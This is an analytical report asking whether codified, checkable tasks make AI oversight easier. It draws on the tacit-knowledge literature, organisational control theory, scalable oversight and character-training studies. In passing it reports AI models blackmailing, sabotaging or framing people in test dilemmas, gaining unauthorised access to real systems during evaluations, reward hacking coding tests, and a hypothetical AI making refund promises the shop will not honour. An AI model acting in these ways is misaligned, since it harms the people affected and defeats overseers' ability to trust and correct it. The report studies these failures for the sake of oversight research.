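# Does the codifiability of a task predict how well humans can oversee AI performing it?

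## Codified work, tacit work and what overseeing an AI involves

Codifiability is the degree to which someone can write down the knowledge a task needs so that a newcomer could use it. The rules for working out income tax are highly codifiable, while a wine buyer's sense of which young vintage will age well is much less so. Economists and sociologists have studied this difference for decades, mostly to explain how skills pass between people and firms, and labour economists later used it to explain which jobs computers could take over. People now give AI systems both kinds of work, and someone has to judge whether the results are good.

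The overseer is the person who decides whether to accept, correct or reward an AI's work. Oversight accuracy is how often the overseer's verdict is right. The codifiability hypothesis is that the more codifiable a task is, the more accurately humans can oversee AI doing it.

The work people call codifiable tends to have several features at once, and each helps a reviewer in a different way. Explicit procedures allow a procedure check, in which the reviewer compares the steps the AI took with the steps the manual prescribes. Checkable outputs allow an outcome check, in which the reviewer judges the result regardless of how the AI produced it. Both checks presuppose some ground truth, meaning a standard of correctness that makes the reviewer's own verdict right or wrong. Codifiable work usually has a stable ground truth that competent people agree on.

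### Three tasks

Preparing a payroll has all of these features. An employee who worked 45 hours in a week at $20 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours, earned $950 before deductions, and published tables determine most of the deductions. A reviewer can follow the steps or redo the calculation, and any accountant should get the same answer.

Finding a mathematical proof is different, because there is no manual for it. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes starts with any finite list of primes, multiplies them all together and adds one. Dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the new number's prime factors are all missing from the list. Every finite list of primes is therefore incomplete. A patient schoolchild can check this argument, but no procedure led Euclid to it. If someone writes a proof in a suitable formal language, a program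 called a proof checker can confirm every step. A proof checker is one example of a verifier, which is any program, answer key or other device that returns a verdict on an output.

A funding agency choosing between research proposals can write eligibility rules and a scoring form, but somebody still has to judge how original or feasible each proposal is. Results from the funded projects arrive years later, and most rejected projects never run, so nobody learns what they would have produced. Good scientists also disagree about what would count as success.

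| Task | Explicit procedures | Checkable outputs | Stable ground truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing a payroll | Yes, in law and company rules | Yes, by recalculation | Yes, until the law changes |
| Finding a proof | None for the search | Yes, fully so once the proof is formal | Yes |
| Choosing a research proposal | For the paperwork only | Barely, and years late | Disputed |

Mathematical proofs fit poorly with the hypothesis that more codifiable tasks are easier to oversee. The know-how for finding a proof is about as hard to write down as anything people do, yet a finished proof is easier to check than most office work.

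### What people know and cannot tell

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do or judge but have not stated, or cannot state. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His opening examples were cycling and swimming. A person can cycle well with no idea, or the wrong idea, of how balancing works.

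Polanyi bases his explanation on two kinds of awareness. A cyclist has focal awareness of the road and subsidiary awareness of the countless small muscular adjustments they rely on in order to attend to it. People can describe what they attend to, but they are vague or ignorant about what they merely rely on. If they switch their attention to it, their performance fails, as when a batsman looks at the bat instead of the ball.

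Polanyi answered two objections to his claim that people know more than they can tell. The first is that motion studies can identify the muscular acts in a skill. Polanyi replied that the cyclist could already ride before anyone did the study, and that a learner who has mastered the separate acts must still discover how to combine them. The second objection is that people teach skills all the time. Polanyi replied that teaching works only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, and to that extent the teacher has not defined what to do. The pupil has to discover the missing part alone. The reply about motion studies is a substantial concession, because it leaves open the possibility that knowledge which is tacit today may later be written down.

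Polanyi's other examples are closer to oversight because they involve judging rather than doing. Medical students read lists of symptoms in textbooks but still have to learn at the bedside what a disease looks like. Insect taxonomists need years of practice before they can reliably classify a new specimen. British police of the time built likenesses of suspects from 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins, but used the composite only as one clue among others. A witness who could not have described the suspect might still pick the right person out of a line. If expert judgement works this way, an overseer could judge uncodified work accurately without being able to give any reasons. This is probably the best argument against the codifiability hypothesis, but Polanyi gave no error rates for his examples, and witnesses sometimes pick the wrong person.

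Recognition can also depend on the form of the evidence. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking. An overseer who sees only the final text of an AI's work may similarly lack clues that watching the work in progress would provide.

Polanyi described an experiment in which psychologists showed a person nonsense syllables and gave an electric shock after certain ones. The person came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables but, when questioned, named the wrong ones. Experts asked to write down how they tell good work from bad may likewise judge correctly but explain their judgement wrongly.

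### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

People "cannot tell" what they know for very different reasons. The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent much of his career watching physicists learn from one another, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated only because someone is keeping it secret or does not realise that another person needs to hear it. In his early research, Collins followed scientists who were learning to build a new type of laser. Much of what they could learn only through contact with people who had already built one was relational tacit knowledge. A payroll clerk who knows that one department always files its timesheets a week late, but has never thought to mention it, also has this kind of knowledge.

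Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of how human bodies work, and the usual example is cycling. Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* gives the hypothetical example of a patient whose rash comes and goes with slight changes in body temperature and in the level of an antibody. The patient cannot report the pattern because people barely sense such temperature changes and cannot sense antibody levels at all. A machine that measured both continuously could make the pattern explicit.

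Collective tacit knowledge consists of context-dependent judgements that people can make only because they belong to a society or group. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can do much of the work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Similarly, everyone in a martial art knows that smashing an opponent's head with a baseball bat is not an acceptable move, even though it would be one way to win.

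Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that they cannot do so with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". Collins includes this qualification because some genius may one day explain the social scientifically. Henry finds in the book behind this scheme a convincing argument for a stronger claim, that collective knowledge can never become wholly explicit.

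For Collins, "explicit" does not quite mean "codifiable", though, because he counts building a machine as a way of making knowledge explicit. An equation for balancing a bicycle might let an engineer build a self-balancing one without helping a child learn to ride, so somatic knowledge can be explicit and still be of little use to a human newcomer.

It is hard to say how much expert know-how is of each kind, partly because the kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them. Henry and colleagues video-recorded doctors and patients during routine visits, then interviewed them using the recordings. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, in this case things the participants had not noticed at the time. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to write expertise down, but the method was bound to favour relational knowledge because interviews bring out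 what people can put into words.

The funding task has a better case study. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor that attacked the accepted way of detecting the waves. They all chose to ignore it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, list eight reasons, which Collins assembled from the physicists' answers and his own knowledge of the field. A clerk could look up some of them: the physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, and the author had little record of scientific accomplishment. Another reason, that the journal and the paper kept citing the same small circle, is half-codifiable, because somebody could build an index of self-citation but it is hard to know where to set the cut-off. The rest are hard to write down. They include tacit aspects of style, a sense that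 the paper was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and years of training that had directed the physicists' attention elsewhere.

The paper's presentation did not give it away. One physicist called it professionally done, with clear figures and equations that were mostly explained. Language models easily produce that kind of polish, so an overseer could not safely rely on it. However, the case is weak evidence about the accuracy of such judgments. It involves only one paper, which Collins had expected the physicists to reject, and the only standard for calling their decision right is the consensus of the same community.

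### The codebook argument

Some economists suspected that their colleagues were calling knowledge tacit merely because nobody had written it down. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to the subject. Their central concept is the codebook, an authorised dictionary or set of rules that members of a group use to interpret their documents and messages.

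Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, goes through each branch of their classification. They leave aside knowledge that nobody could put into words, as "not very interesting" for their purposes. Knowledge that a group has recorded and refers to needs no explanation either, because a codebook exists and is in use. That leaves knowledge that people could articulate but apparently have not.

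Some work that seems tacit does have a codebook. In a highly codified field, members of a research group may know the rules so well that they consult the codebook only when a dispute breaks out or someone's memory fails. A visitor who sees them coordinating without documents may then report tacit knowledge. According to Cowan and colleagues, many of the studies showing that tacit knowledge is crucial rest on casual observation of this kind.

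In other cases nobody ever wrote a codebook. A group that agrees about what it is doing has no need to write its rules down. If a dispute arises, a body with the authority to settle it may write them. Without such a body, the group tends to follow a guru. Whether to codify then depends on the costs and benefits, and the costs can be large. Somebody has to develop the concepts and vocabulary, get quarrelling experts to agree on a text, and keep it consistent as entries are added. Kimble also reports a suggestion by the economists Cohendet and Steinmueller that investment in codification brings increasing returns where the situation is stable and roughly constant returns where the shared context keeps changing. Payroll rules, for example, are worth writing because one text covers many payslips, whereas a codebook for "promising research" would need rewriting whenever the field changed.

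If Cowan and colleagues are right, a lot of uncodified work could be codified. An overseer of supposedly tacit work could ask for the forgotten manual, or pay for a new one, and then check whether the AI followed it.

Their critics reply that people need know-how to read a codebook. In Duguid's version of the argument, as Kimble reports it, a message that carried full instructions for its own use would still need a codebook to make those instructions clear. Either codebooks explain themselves, which is circular, or each one needs another to explain it, without end. Decades earlier, Polanyi had similarly argued that no statement carries conviction until someone understands it, and that all understanding is tacit. The problem arises even in payroll, where the rules require withholding tax from an employee's wages, but somebody has to decide whether a delivery driver who sets her own hours is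 an employee. The authorities can publish guidance on that, but the guidance will also contain terms that need interpreting.

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, add that Cowan and colleagues conflate knowledge about the world (know-what) with skill (know-how). They argue that a body of knowledge can rarely be completely codified without losing some of its original character, and that codifying is not always progress. Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, draws on the philosopher John Searle to reject the sharp division between tacit and codified knowledge. Kimble gives an example of what codification can lose. In its early attempts at knowledge management, Xerox recorded how it thought its employees should do their work and ignored how they actually did it, which later proved vital.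 An overseer who judged a good worker by such a record would mark good work as wrong.

The regress argument shows only that no text helps a reader who has no prior knowledge. Many texts still work well for readers who have some. Cowan and colleagues themselves grant that what is codified for one person may be tacit for a second and incomprehensible to a third. So a claim that a task is codifiable is incomplete until it specifies what the newcomer already knows. A payroll manual suits a trained bookkeeper, a printed proof suits a mathematician, and a formal proof suits a program. How much the overseer has to know already is a separate, large question.

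### Putting a number on codifiability

To test the hypothesis properly, a researcher needs some way to measure codifiability. One of the earliest serious attempts came out of research on multinational companies. In work first published in 1993, Kogut and Zander (2003), in *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation*, sent questionnaires to engineers who knew the history of major Swedish innovations, among them a milk sterilizer, a ball bearing and a telephone switching system. They built three scales:

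- **Codifiability** came from four statements: that someone could write a useful manual for the manufacturing process, that extensive documentation of its critical parts exists, and that large parts of the manufacturing control sit in adapted standard software or in software developed in-house.
- **Teachability** came from five statements about how easily new staff learn the work by talking to skilled colleagues or studying blueprints, how quick the training is, and whether ordinary high school or vocational training prepares them for it.
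- **Complexity** added up how important four types of process are to making the product: changing a material's physical characteristics, changing its shape, giving it exact dimensions, and assembling parts.

They rescaled each answer to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that no single item could dominate, and summed the answers. The engineers reported on 35 innovations, which the firms had transferred to foreign sites 82 times. Half of those transfers went to wholly owned subsidiaries. The other 41 went to joint ventures, licensees and other outside parties. The statistical model predicts *p*, the probability that a firm kept a transfer in the family:

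ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant − 0.32 × codifiability + 0.26 × complexity − 0.21 × teachability + small terms for the technology's age and the number of earlier transfers

Firms tended to keep technology inside the company when it was hard to codify, hard to teach or complex, and to license out the rest. With the other variables held fixed, a technology one standard deviation more codifiable had about half the odds of going to a wholly owned subsidiary. The three main coefficients are statistically significant, unlike the two small ones.

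One correlation in the descriptive statistics bears more directly on the codifiability hypothesis. Codifiability and teachability were almost uncorrelated (0.02), although they seem as if they should be related. In this manufacturing sample, whether someone could document a process was almost unrelated to how easily a new worker could learn it. Complexity and teachability were much more closely related, with a correlation of 0.46 in absolute value.

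Zander and Kogut (1995), in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, found that codification and ease of teaching influenced how fast a capability moved to a new site. They had worried that whatever made knowledge easy to pass on inside the firm would also make it easy for competitors to copy. But the time competitors took to imitate a product depended instead on how common the manufacturing knowledge already was among them and how steadily the innovator kept improving the product or process.

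These scales are useful, with some reservations. They record one engineer's perceptions of each innovation, or occasionally those of two engineers answering different parts, and the 82 transfers are not independent observations because they involve only 35 technologies. The bigger limitation for this report is that the model explains whom a firm trusted with its know-how. The study did not measure how well an outsider could tell good production from bad, so it provides no evidence either way about oversight.

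### Why machine learning makes the question new

For most of the history of computing, the codifiability hypothesis would have been hard to test because computers did hardly any uncodified work. A conventional program follows instructions, so a programmer had to understand a task step by step before a computer could perform it. People kept doing the work they could not describe. The economist David Autor called this obstacle Polanyi's paradox.

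Somebody had to write down the rules a conventional program followed, which had the side effect of making the program easier to oversee. If a payroll system calculated overtime wrongly, an auditor could open the relevant rule and compare it with the law. Large programs are hard to read and full of bugs, but the auditor at least had a text in which to look for the mistake.

Machine learning removes that guarantee. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor describes how computer scientists try to get round the paradox by building machines that learn from human examples and so infer rules that people apply without understanding them. A model trained on enough past proposals and funding decisions may reproduce a panel's taste, even though no panel member ever managed to state it. What the model has learned is stored in numerical weights, which an overseer cannot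 read as a list of steps. Budding argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) that language models can themselves acquire tacit knowledge, in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. If so, neither the expert nor the model can give the overseer written rules for the task.

Collins and Thorne are more doubtful about how much models can learn. They argue that new scientific knowledge forms largely in conversation among closed groups of specialists, while language models build on what people have written. They therefore expect models to be more reliable once a field's consensus is in print than while it is still forming. This claim about where models get their knowledge is compatible with strong performance on tasks that supply their own test, as mathematics does. If they are right, an experienced physicist overseeing an AI's recommendations in the funding task has knowledge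 the AI lacks.

However, the overseer may not be an experienced physicist. In 2014, Autor described the obstacles to automating adaptability, common sense and creativity as immense. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he credited AI with combining information and rules with acquired experience, and argued that it could let a wider range of workers take on decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers, engineers and professors. If that happens, many of the people checking the AI will know less about the work than the people who used to do it.

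### Accepting, correcting and rewarding

The three acts that make up oversight require different things of the overseer. To accept or refuse a piece of work, the overseer only has to judge whether it is acceptable, and tacit recognition may be enough for that. To correct it, the overseer has to find the fault and say or show what would be better. Rewarding work feeds the overseer's judgment back into training, so an overseer who keeps rewarding the same payroll error teaches the AI to make it, rather than just letting through one bad payroll.

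Training from human feedback uses such verdicts. People rate an AI's outputs or say which of two they prefer. Developers usually train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the AI so that its outputs score well with that model. Because nobody has to state the criteria, the AI can learn from people's tacit judgement.

Training from automatic verifiers replaces the person with a tool such as a proof checker, a set of software tests or an answer key. The checking can be repeated millions of times with little effort, and the training rewards exactly what the tool checks.

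Either method can produce reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. A coding model might detect the tests and return the expected answers without solving the problem. Collins's fighter with the baseball bat similarly satisfies the scoring rule but breaks a standard that nobody thought to include in it.

Some criteria fall between what a program can check and what an expert can only sense. A criterion is articulable if someone can put it into words that another judge can apply, even if no program can check it. "The budget covers the staff the proposal describes" is articulable, but a feel for crankiness may not be. A rubric is a written list of articulable criteria, usually weighted, that a person or another AI can apply.

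This makes it easy to confuse how readily developers can train an AI on a task with how well another AI can grade it and how accurately a human can oversee it. A large archive of past funding decisions might make it easy to train a model that imitates the panel, and a second model might grade those imitations much as the panel would. Neither result would show whether a programme officer can spot a bad recommendation from the AI. In the proof task, by contrast, a proof checker gives a clear training signal and a human can rely on its verdict without following the argument, but someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

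Scalable oversight refers to methods that aim to let people supervise AI on work they could not judge unaided. Examples include having one AI criticise another's answer, staging a debate between two AIs in front of a human judge, and splitting a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. In most of these methods, the overseer relies partly on an AI's judgement of the work. Researchers can therefore measure how well the assisting AI finds faults, or how often the human reaches the right verdict with its help, and the two results may differ.

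## Two ways to supervise: by the procedure or by the result

Organisation theorists have long asked how managers can tell whether employees are doing their jobs well. They distinguished between whether a manager knows which steps lead to a good result and whether the manager can measure that result. People tend to conflate the two when they call a task "codifiable". *Control* (Eisenhardt, 1985) traces the distinction to the sociologist James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967). *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) gave it the form that Eisenhardt later tested.

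Ouchi starts from a puzzle at the parts distribution division of a large company. Its purchasing department had 22 employees and bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored and shipped the items needed about 1,400 employees, of whom about 150 were managers. A purchasing agent would ask three or four manufacturers for a price, consider what was known of their reliability, and choose one, without having to know how it made the part. The warehouse foreman, by contrast, watched people pick and pack, asked them why they were doing a job a particular way, held them to written rules, and looked at each worker's output at the end of the day.

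The headcounts are a little misleading, because most of the 1,400 people moved boxes. Managers made up a slightly larger share of the staff in purchasing (3 out of 22). The comparison works better if we count the purchasing agents as overseers, since a handful of them controlled 3,000 suppliers by looking only at what the suppliers offered and delivered.

### The four combinations

Supervisors can check the procedure if they understand how the steps of the work produce its result, and they can check the outcome if the output is measurable. Ouchi calls that understanding "knowledge of the transformation process", and Eisenhardt calls it task programmability. Either condition can hold without the other, so there are four combinations. Each cell of the table below gives Ouchi's own example, followed by a second one.

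| | Overseer knows which steps work | Overseer does not know which steps work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Overseer can measure the result** | Either check: the Apollo programme; preparing a payroll | Outcome check only: buying for a fashion boutique; finding a proof |
| **Overseer cannot measure the result** | Procedure check only: a tin-can plant; a safety inspection | Neither check: a research laboratory; choosing a research proposal |

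In the Apollo programme, engineers could specify every step of getting a crewed capsule to the Moon and back, and it was obvious whether a mission had succeeded. Ouchi argues that an organisation able to check either the steps or the result will normally use whichever check is cheaper. For Apollo, though, a single failure was too serious to risk, so hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step. Payroll errors are usually easy to correct, so an employer can wait for the payslips and recalculate a sample. An outcome check always comes after the work, which makes it a poor safeguard for an AI that can wire money or delete files.

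Ouchi's example of work that can be checked only by its procedure is a tin-can plant, where a manager who sees every worker and machine doing the right thing knows that proper cans are coming out "even without looking". The example is odd because anyone could also check the result by testing whether a can leaks.

A safety inspection is a better example. A lift inspector has a list of parts to examine and tests to run, but serious failures are very rare. Suppose a properly inspected lift fails badly once in 10,000 years of service, and a carelessly inspected one three times as often. An overseer of 1,000 lifts would have about a 90% chance of a year with no serious failures if the inspections were good, and about a 74% chance if they were careless. A year without serious failures is therefore very weak evidence about the inspector. The overseer learns much more by finding out whether the inspector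 really tested the brakes. However, this check doesn't catch mistakes in the list itself. If the list omits a part that wears out, every inspector who follows it will pass the check, and it may take years of accidents before anyone notices the omission.

In the boutique example, Ouchi assumes that nobody can say what makes a good fashion buyer, so no set of rules would guarantee success. The owner can still measure how far each buyer's leftover dresses have to be marked down, how quickly the stock sells, and how much profit it makes. Finding a proof belongs in the same cell, but checking the outcome is more reliable there because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how the mathematician found it. A buyer who chose good coats can still have poor sales figures if the winter is warm.

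No rules of behaviour lead reliably to a breakthrough in a corporate research laboratory, and Ouchi estimated in 1979 that people may take ten, twenty or even fifty years to fully appreciate an obscure discovery. Choosing between research proposals has the same two problems. A manager could still count something, such as publications, but Ouchi warned that measuring under these conditions tends to reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior", which is essentially reward hacking.

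Most jobs, like running a funding competition, contain work from more than one cell. Ouchi supposes that an organisation can write a fairly small set of rules for 90% of what happens and leave superiors to decide the other 10%. That approach is reasonable for a warehouse, but it is less reassuring if the serious mistakes are concentrated in the 10%, as they may well be when an AI handles the routine cases almost perfectly.

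### A test in 54 shops

Eisenhardt combined Ouchi's scheme with agency theory, the branch of economics about how one person (the principal) should contract with another (the agent) to do some work. A principal who can see what the agent does can pay for the right behaviour. Otherwise the principal has to either buy information about the agent's behaviour, for instance by hiring more supervisors, or pay for results. Results depend partly on luck, so an agent paid for results bears a risk and will want extra pay for bearing it.

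To see whether real firms behave this way, Eisenhardt approached all 95 specialty shops in a suburban shopping centre in the San Francisco Bay Area and got usable answers from 54. They sold things like clothes, cameras, toys and cheese, and had about eight employees on average. Store managers filled in a questionnaire, and in most shops one or two salespeople also answered some of the questions. Thirty-three of the shops paid salespeople a salary or an hourly wage, which Eisenhardt treated as control by behaviour. The other 21 paid commission of at least 30% of total pay, which she treated as control by outcome.

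Each of her four hypotheses names a condition that should make a salary more likely:

| Salary should be more likely when ... | What Eisenhardt measured | F | Significant at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the task is more programmable | level of service, effort customers put into buying, minutes spent per buyer, training time | 27.8 | 1% |
| managers can observe staff more easily | floor space, number of employees, salespeople per supervisor | 6.1 | 5% |
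| measuring outcomes costs more | number of shops in the chain, family or corporate ownership | 4.7 | 5% |
| outcomes are more uncertain | number of local competitors, failure rates for that type of shop in 1975 and 1979 | 3.6 | 10% |

The F statistic compares the variation that a variable explains with the variation left over, so a larger value is stronger evidence that the variable matters. Programmability was by far the best predictor. Shops tended to pay salaries when staff mostly rang up purchases, and commission when staff spent a long time helping each customer. The price of the goods and the share of men on the sales staff, which earlier research had linked to pay levels, added almost nothing to the prediction.

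Eisenhardt describes programmability as "strongly related" to the choice of pay scheme. The four variables together explained 49% of the variation. If the F values are the usual tests of each variable with the others held fixed, programmability alone accounts for about 36% of the variation that the other three leave unexplained. Eisenhardt also used the variables to predict whether each shop paid salary or commission, and was right for 45 of the 54 (83%). Guessing "salary" every time would have been right for 33 (61%). She appears to have tested the predictions on the same shops she used to fit the model, which would inflate the accuracy. The relationship is still strong by the standards of social science, but the data come from a single shopping centre.

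The relationship is also not quite one with codifiability, because none of the programmability questions was about whether anyone could write the job down. Eisenhardt treated a high level of service as a sign of low programmability because good service varies with the customer, the product and the time of day. Training time is closer to what Kogut and Zander called teachability, which was almost uncorrelated with codifiability in their Swedish sample.

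More importantly, Eisenhardt studied which kind of supervision firms choose and did not measure how often a manager's opinion of a salesperson was right. She picked retailing partly because it is close to a competitive market, in which inefficient practices should not last. On that assumption, the popularity of commission in high-service shops is indirect evidence that it works there. But commission could be the best available scheme and still be a poor measure of an individual's performance, because sales also depend on the merchandise, its price and the advertising, which Eisenhardt notes the salespeople typically did not control.

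Eisenhardt also found that small chains, for which commission was expensive to administer, tended to have managers who could watch their staff more closely. She takes this as a sign that the two kinds of control can substitute for each other. If so, someone overseeing AI who lacks one check may be able to make up for it by strengthening the other.

### Where the codifiability hypothesis can fail

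A written procedure is enough for a procedure check if following it reliably produces the result and the overseer can see whether the worker followed it. But neither kind of check needs one. An outcome check examines only the result, and a procedure check can rely on tacit knowledge. For example, a driving instructor can tell that a learner is braking too late, but might struggle to write down how late is too late.

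So the codifiability hypothesis correctly predicts that payroll is easier to oversee than choosing research proposals, but it wrongly predicts that a lift inspection is easier to oversee than a proof. The inspection is much more codified, yet an overseer could easily accept a bad one if the inspector ticked a box without doing the test or if the checklist was incomplete. A formal proof leaves little room for that sort of mistake.

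Codifiability will be a poor guide to oversight if people can measure the results of a lot of uncodified work, but a decent one if proofs are a rare exception. The two-by-two table cannot settle this, because it shows which combinations are possible but not how much work falls into each.

Agency theory also needs some adjustment before it applies to AI. It mainly addresses the problem that the principal cannot see what the agent does. With AI this is often easy to solve, because software can log every document the AI opened and every command it ran. But an overseer who can see the steps may still not know which ones are right. A programme officer with a complete log of how an AI compared 200 research proposals could not tell from it whether the AI had given originality too much weight. Logging helps most when the overseer already understands how the task should be done.

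Uncertain outcomes also cause a different problem when an AI does the work. In Eisenhardt's model they are a problem because salespeople dislike risky pay. An AI does not ask for a higher wage to make up for an unlucky year, but luck still misleads an overseer who judges it by results. If the overseer's verdicts feed into training, the AI will learn from the luck as well.

### Values in place of measurement

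When neither check works, Ouchi suggests choosing the right people and making sure they want the right things, which he calls clan control. The research laboratory hires only a few scientists, all of whom learned the values of their profession through a long education. It encourages rituals such as seminars, society meetings and journal articles, which reward the attitudes likely to lead to success even though nobody can tell whether the work will succeed. Hospitals similarly rely on doctors and nurses whose certification is evidence of their integrity as well as their skill.

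One of Ouchi's examples is the Hui and the Tanomoshi, lending societies among Chinese Americans and Japanese Americans that financed new businesses. They made loans that would have been far too risky for a bank, and did not specify the interest rate. This worked because people could join only by birthright, so every borrower belonged to a network of relatives who knew them and would hold them to the group's values. Ouchi argues more generally that an organisation can tolerate great uncertainty about performance only if its members' goals hardly differ from its own.

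The closest equivalent for an AI is character training, in which developers try to give a model good values that it will apply in situations they did not foresee. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes at length the values and behaviour the company intends its Claude models to have. According to the document, it plays a crucial role in training, although Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it. This approach codifies values rather than the steps in any particular task.

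This can help with work that nobody can check only if the values a model learns in one setting carry over to very different ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could get its way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases before any extra training.

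Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well, the obvious remedy, reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI's responses also included reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

They then tried training on conversations much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. This achieved the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice was critical. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

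Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped. In one experiment, it reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The gains from the documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its behaviour.

An experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) may explain why reasons matter so much. They trained models on documents discussing a written specification of the models' values, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. Examples alone evidently don't determine which lesson a model learns. Similarly, a new employee who sees a colleague turn down a gift might conclude that accepting gifts is wrong, or that this gift was too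 small to accept.

There is also plenty of evidence on the other side. Kutasov and colleagues themselves report that training directly on test-like dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike the test. Lindsey (2026), whose team, also at Anthropic, studies the internal workings of models, goes further. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Lindsey presumably took these better methods into account.

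There have also been real failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The models had deliberately been run without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic blames operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, two faults that would make it unwise to leave an employee unsupervised.

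Even the encouraging results come from cases that are easier to check than research judgement. Blackmail is plainly wrong, so the researchers could tell whether the training had worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also found that AI agents could develop training methods that reduced ten kinds of failure, and that the improvements carried over to a held-out benchmark, behavioural audits and larger models. But they deliberately chose failures with public benchmarks so that their verdicts would not depend on fallible human judgement. Nobody has such a benchmark for whether an AI picked the right research proposal. These results do not show that good values carry over from cases people can check to cases they cannot.

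Good values also do not guarantee good judgement. Ouchi's laboratory selects scientists for ability as well as commitment, and a perfectly honest AI could still recommend the wrong proposals. Character training may reduce the number of bad recommendations, but it does not make the overseer better at spotting them.

### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

Ouchi thinks clans cope so badly with turnover and mixed membership that they are almost useless as the main form of control in modern organisations. AI developers replace their models every few months, and people have to establish trust in each new model again. A human recruit also absorbs a profession's values over years of working alongside colleagues, who see how the recruit behaves on ordinary days. An AI's training can socialise it much less thoroughly. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when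 asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. In Ouchi's terms, it is unclear whether such a model has internalised the values or merely complies with them.

Employees also have careers to protect. A scientist who fakes a result may lose theirs when somebody fails to replicate it ten years later, and that risk discourages fraud even where no manager could detect it. Doctors can lose their licences or be sued by their patients. An AI has no licence to lose and no savings to pay damages with, so the liability falls on the people and companies around it. They therefore have a good reason to check its work more carefully, although the work is no easier to check.

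A subtler problem is that managers tend to assume workers do a job roughly as they would themselves. High sales usually mean that a boutique's buyer has chosen stock well, because a person has few other ways to get them. An AI might get them in a way the owner never thought to forbid, such as promising customers refunds that the shop will not honour. Likewise, a human who passes a medical exam almost certainly has many ordinary abilities the exam does not test, such as noticing that the patient has left the room. The same score from an AI is weaker evidence of those abilities.

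In some ways an AI is easier to vet than a person. A developer can test the same model on thousands of staged dilemmas, with no memory of the previous ones, and Lindsey describes techniques for inspecting a model's internal activity directly. An employer can't do either with a job applicant. But misjudging a model can affect more decisions than misjudging one scientist a laboratory hires, because a funding agency may use the same model to review every proposal.

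## Explicit procedures: checking how the AI did the work

An employer doesn't need to trust a payroll system's values if someone can check each step it took. Checking the steps is also an obvious way to catch work that looks fine but isn't. AI agents carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing only their outputs does not reliably catch their errors, so people need to supervise them as they run. If codifiability helps oversight anywhere, it should help here, where the overseer has both a manual and a log of what the AI did.

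### Comparing the log with the rules

To run a procedure check, someone has to state the rules, get a record of what the AI did, compare the two, and decide what to do about any deviations. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) describe AgentPex, a tool that automates most of these steps. They tried it on simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent has to follow a company's written policy while helping a customer.

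In one conversation, an AI agent talks to an airline customer called Sophia, who has seven reservations and thinks she booked some of them by mistake. To check the agent's work, AgentPex uses a language model to turn the agent's instructions into short rules, including 68 about how it should respond and 36 about the order of its steps. AgentPex also predicts which actions Sophia's request will need. A language model then compares the rules and predicted actions with a log of every message the agent sent and every command it issued.

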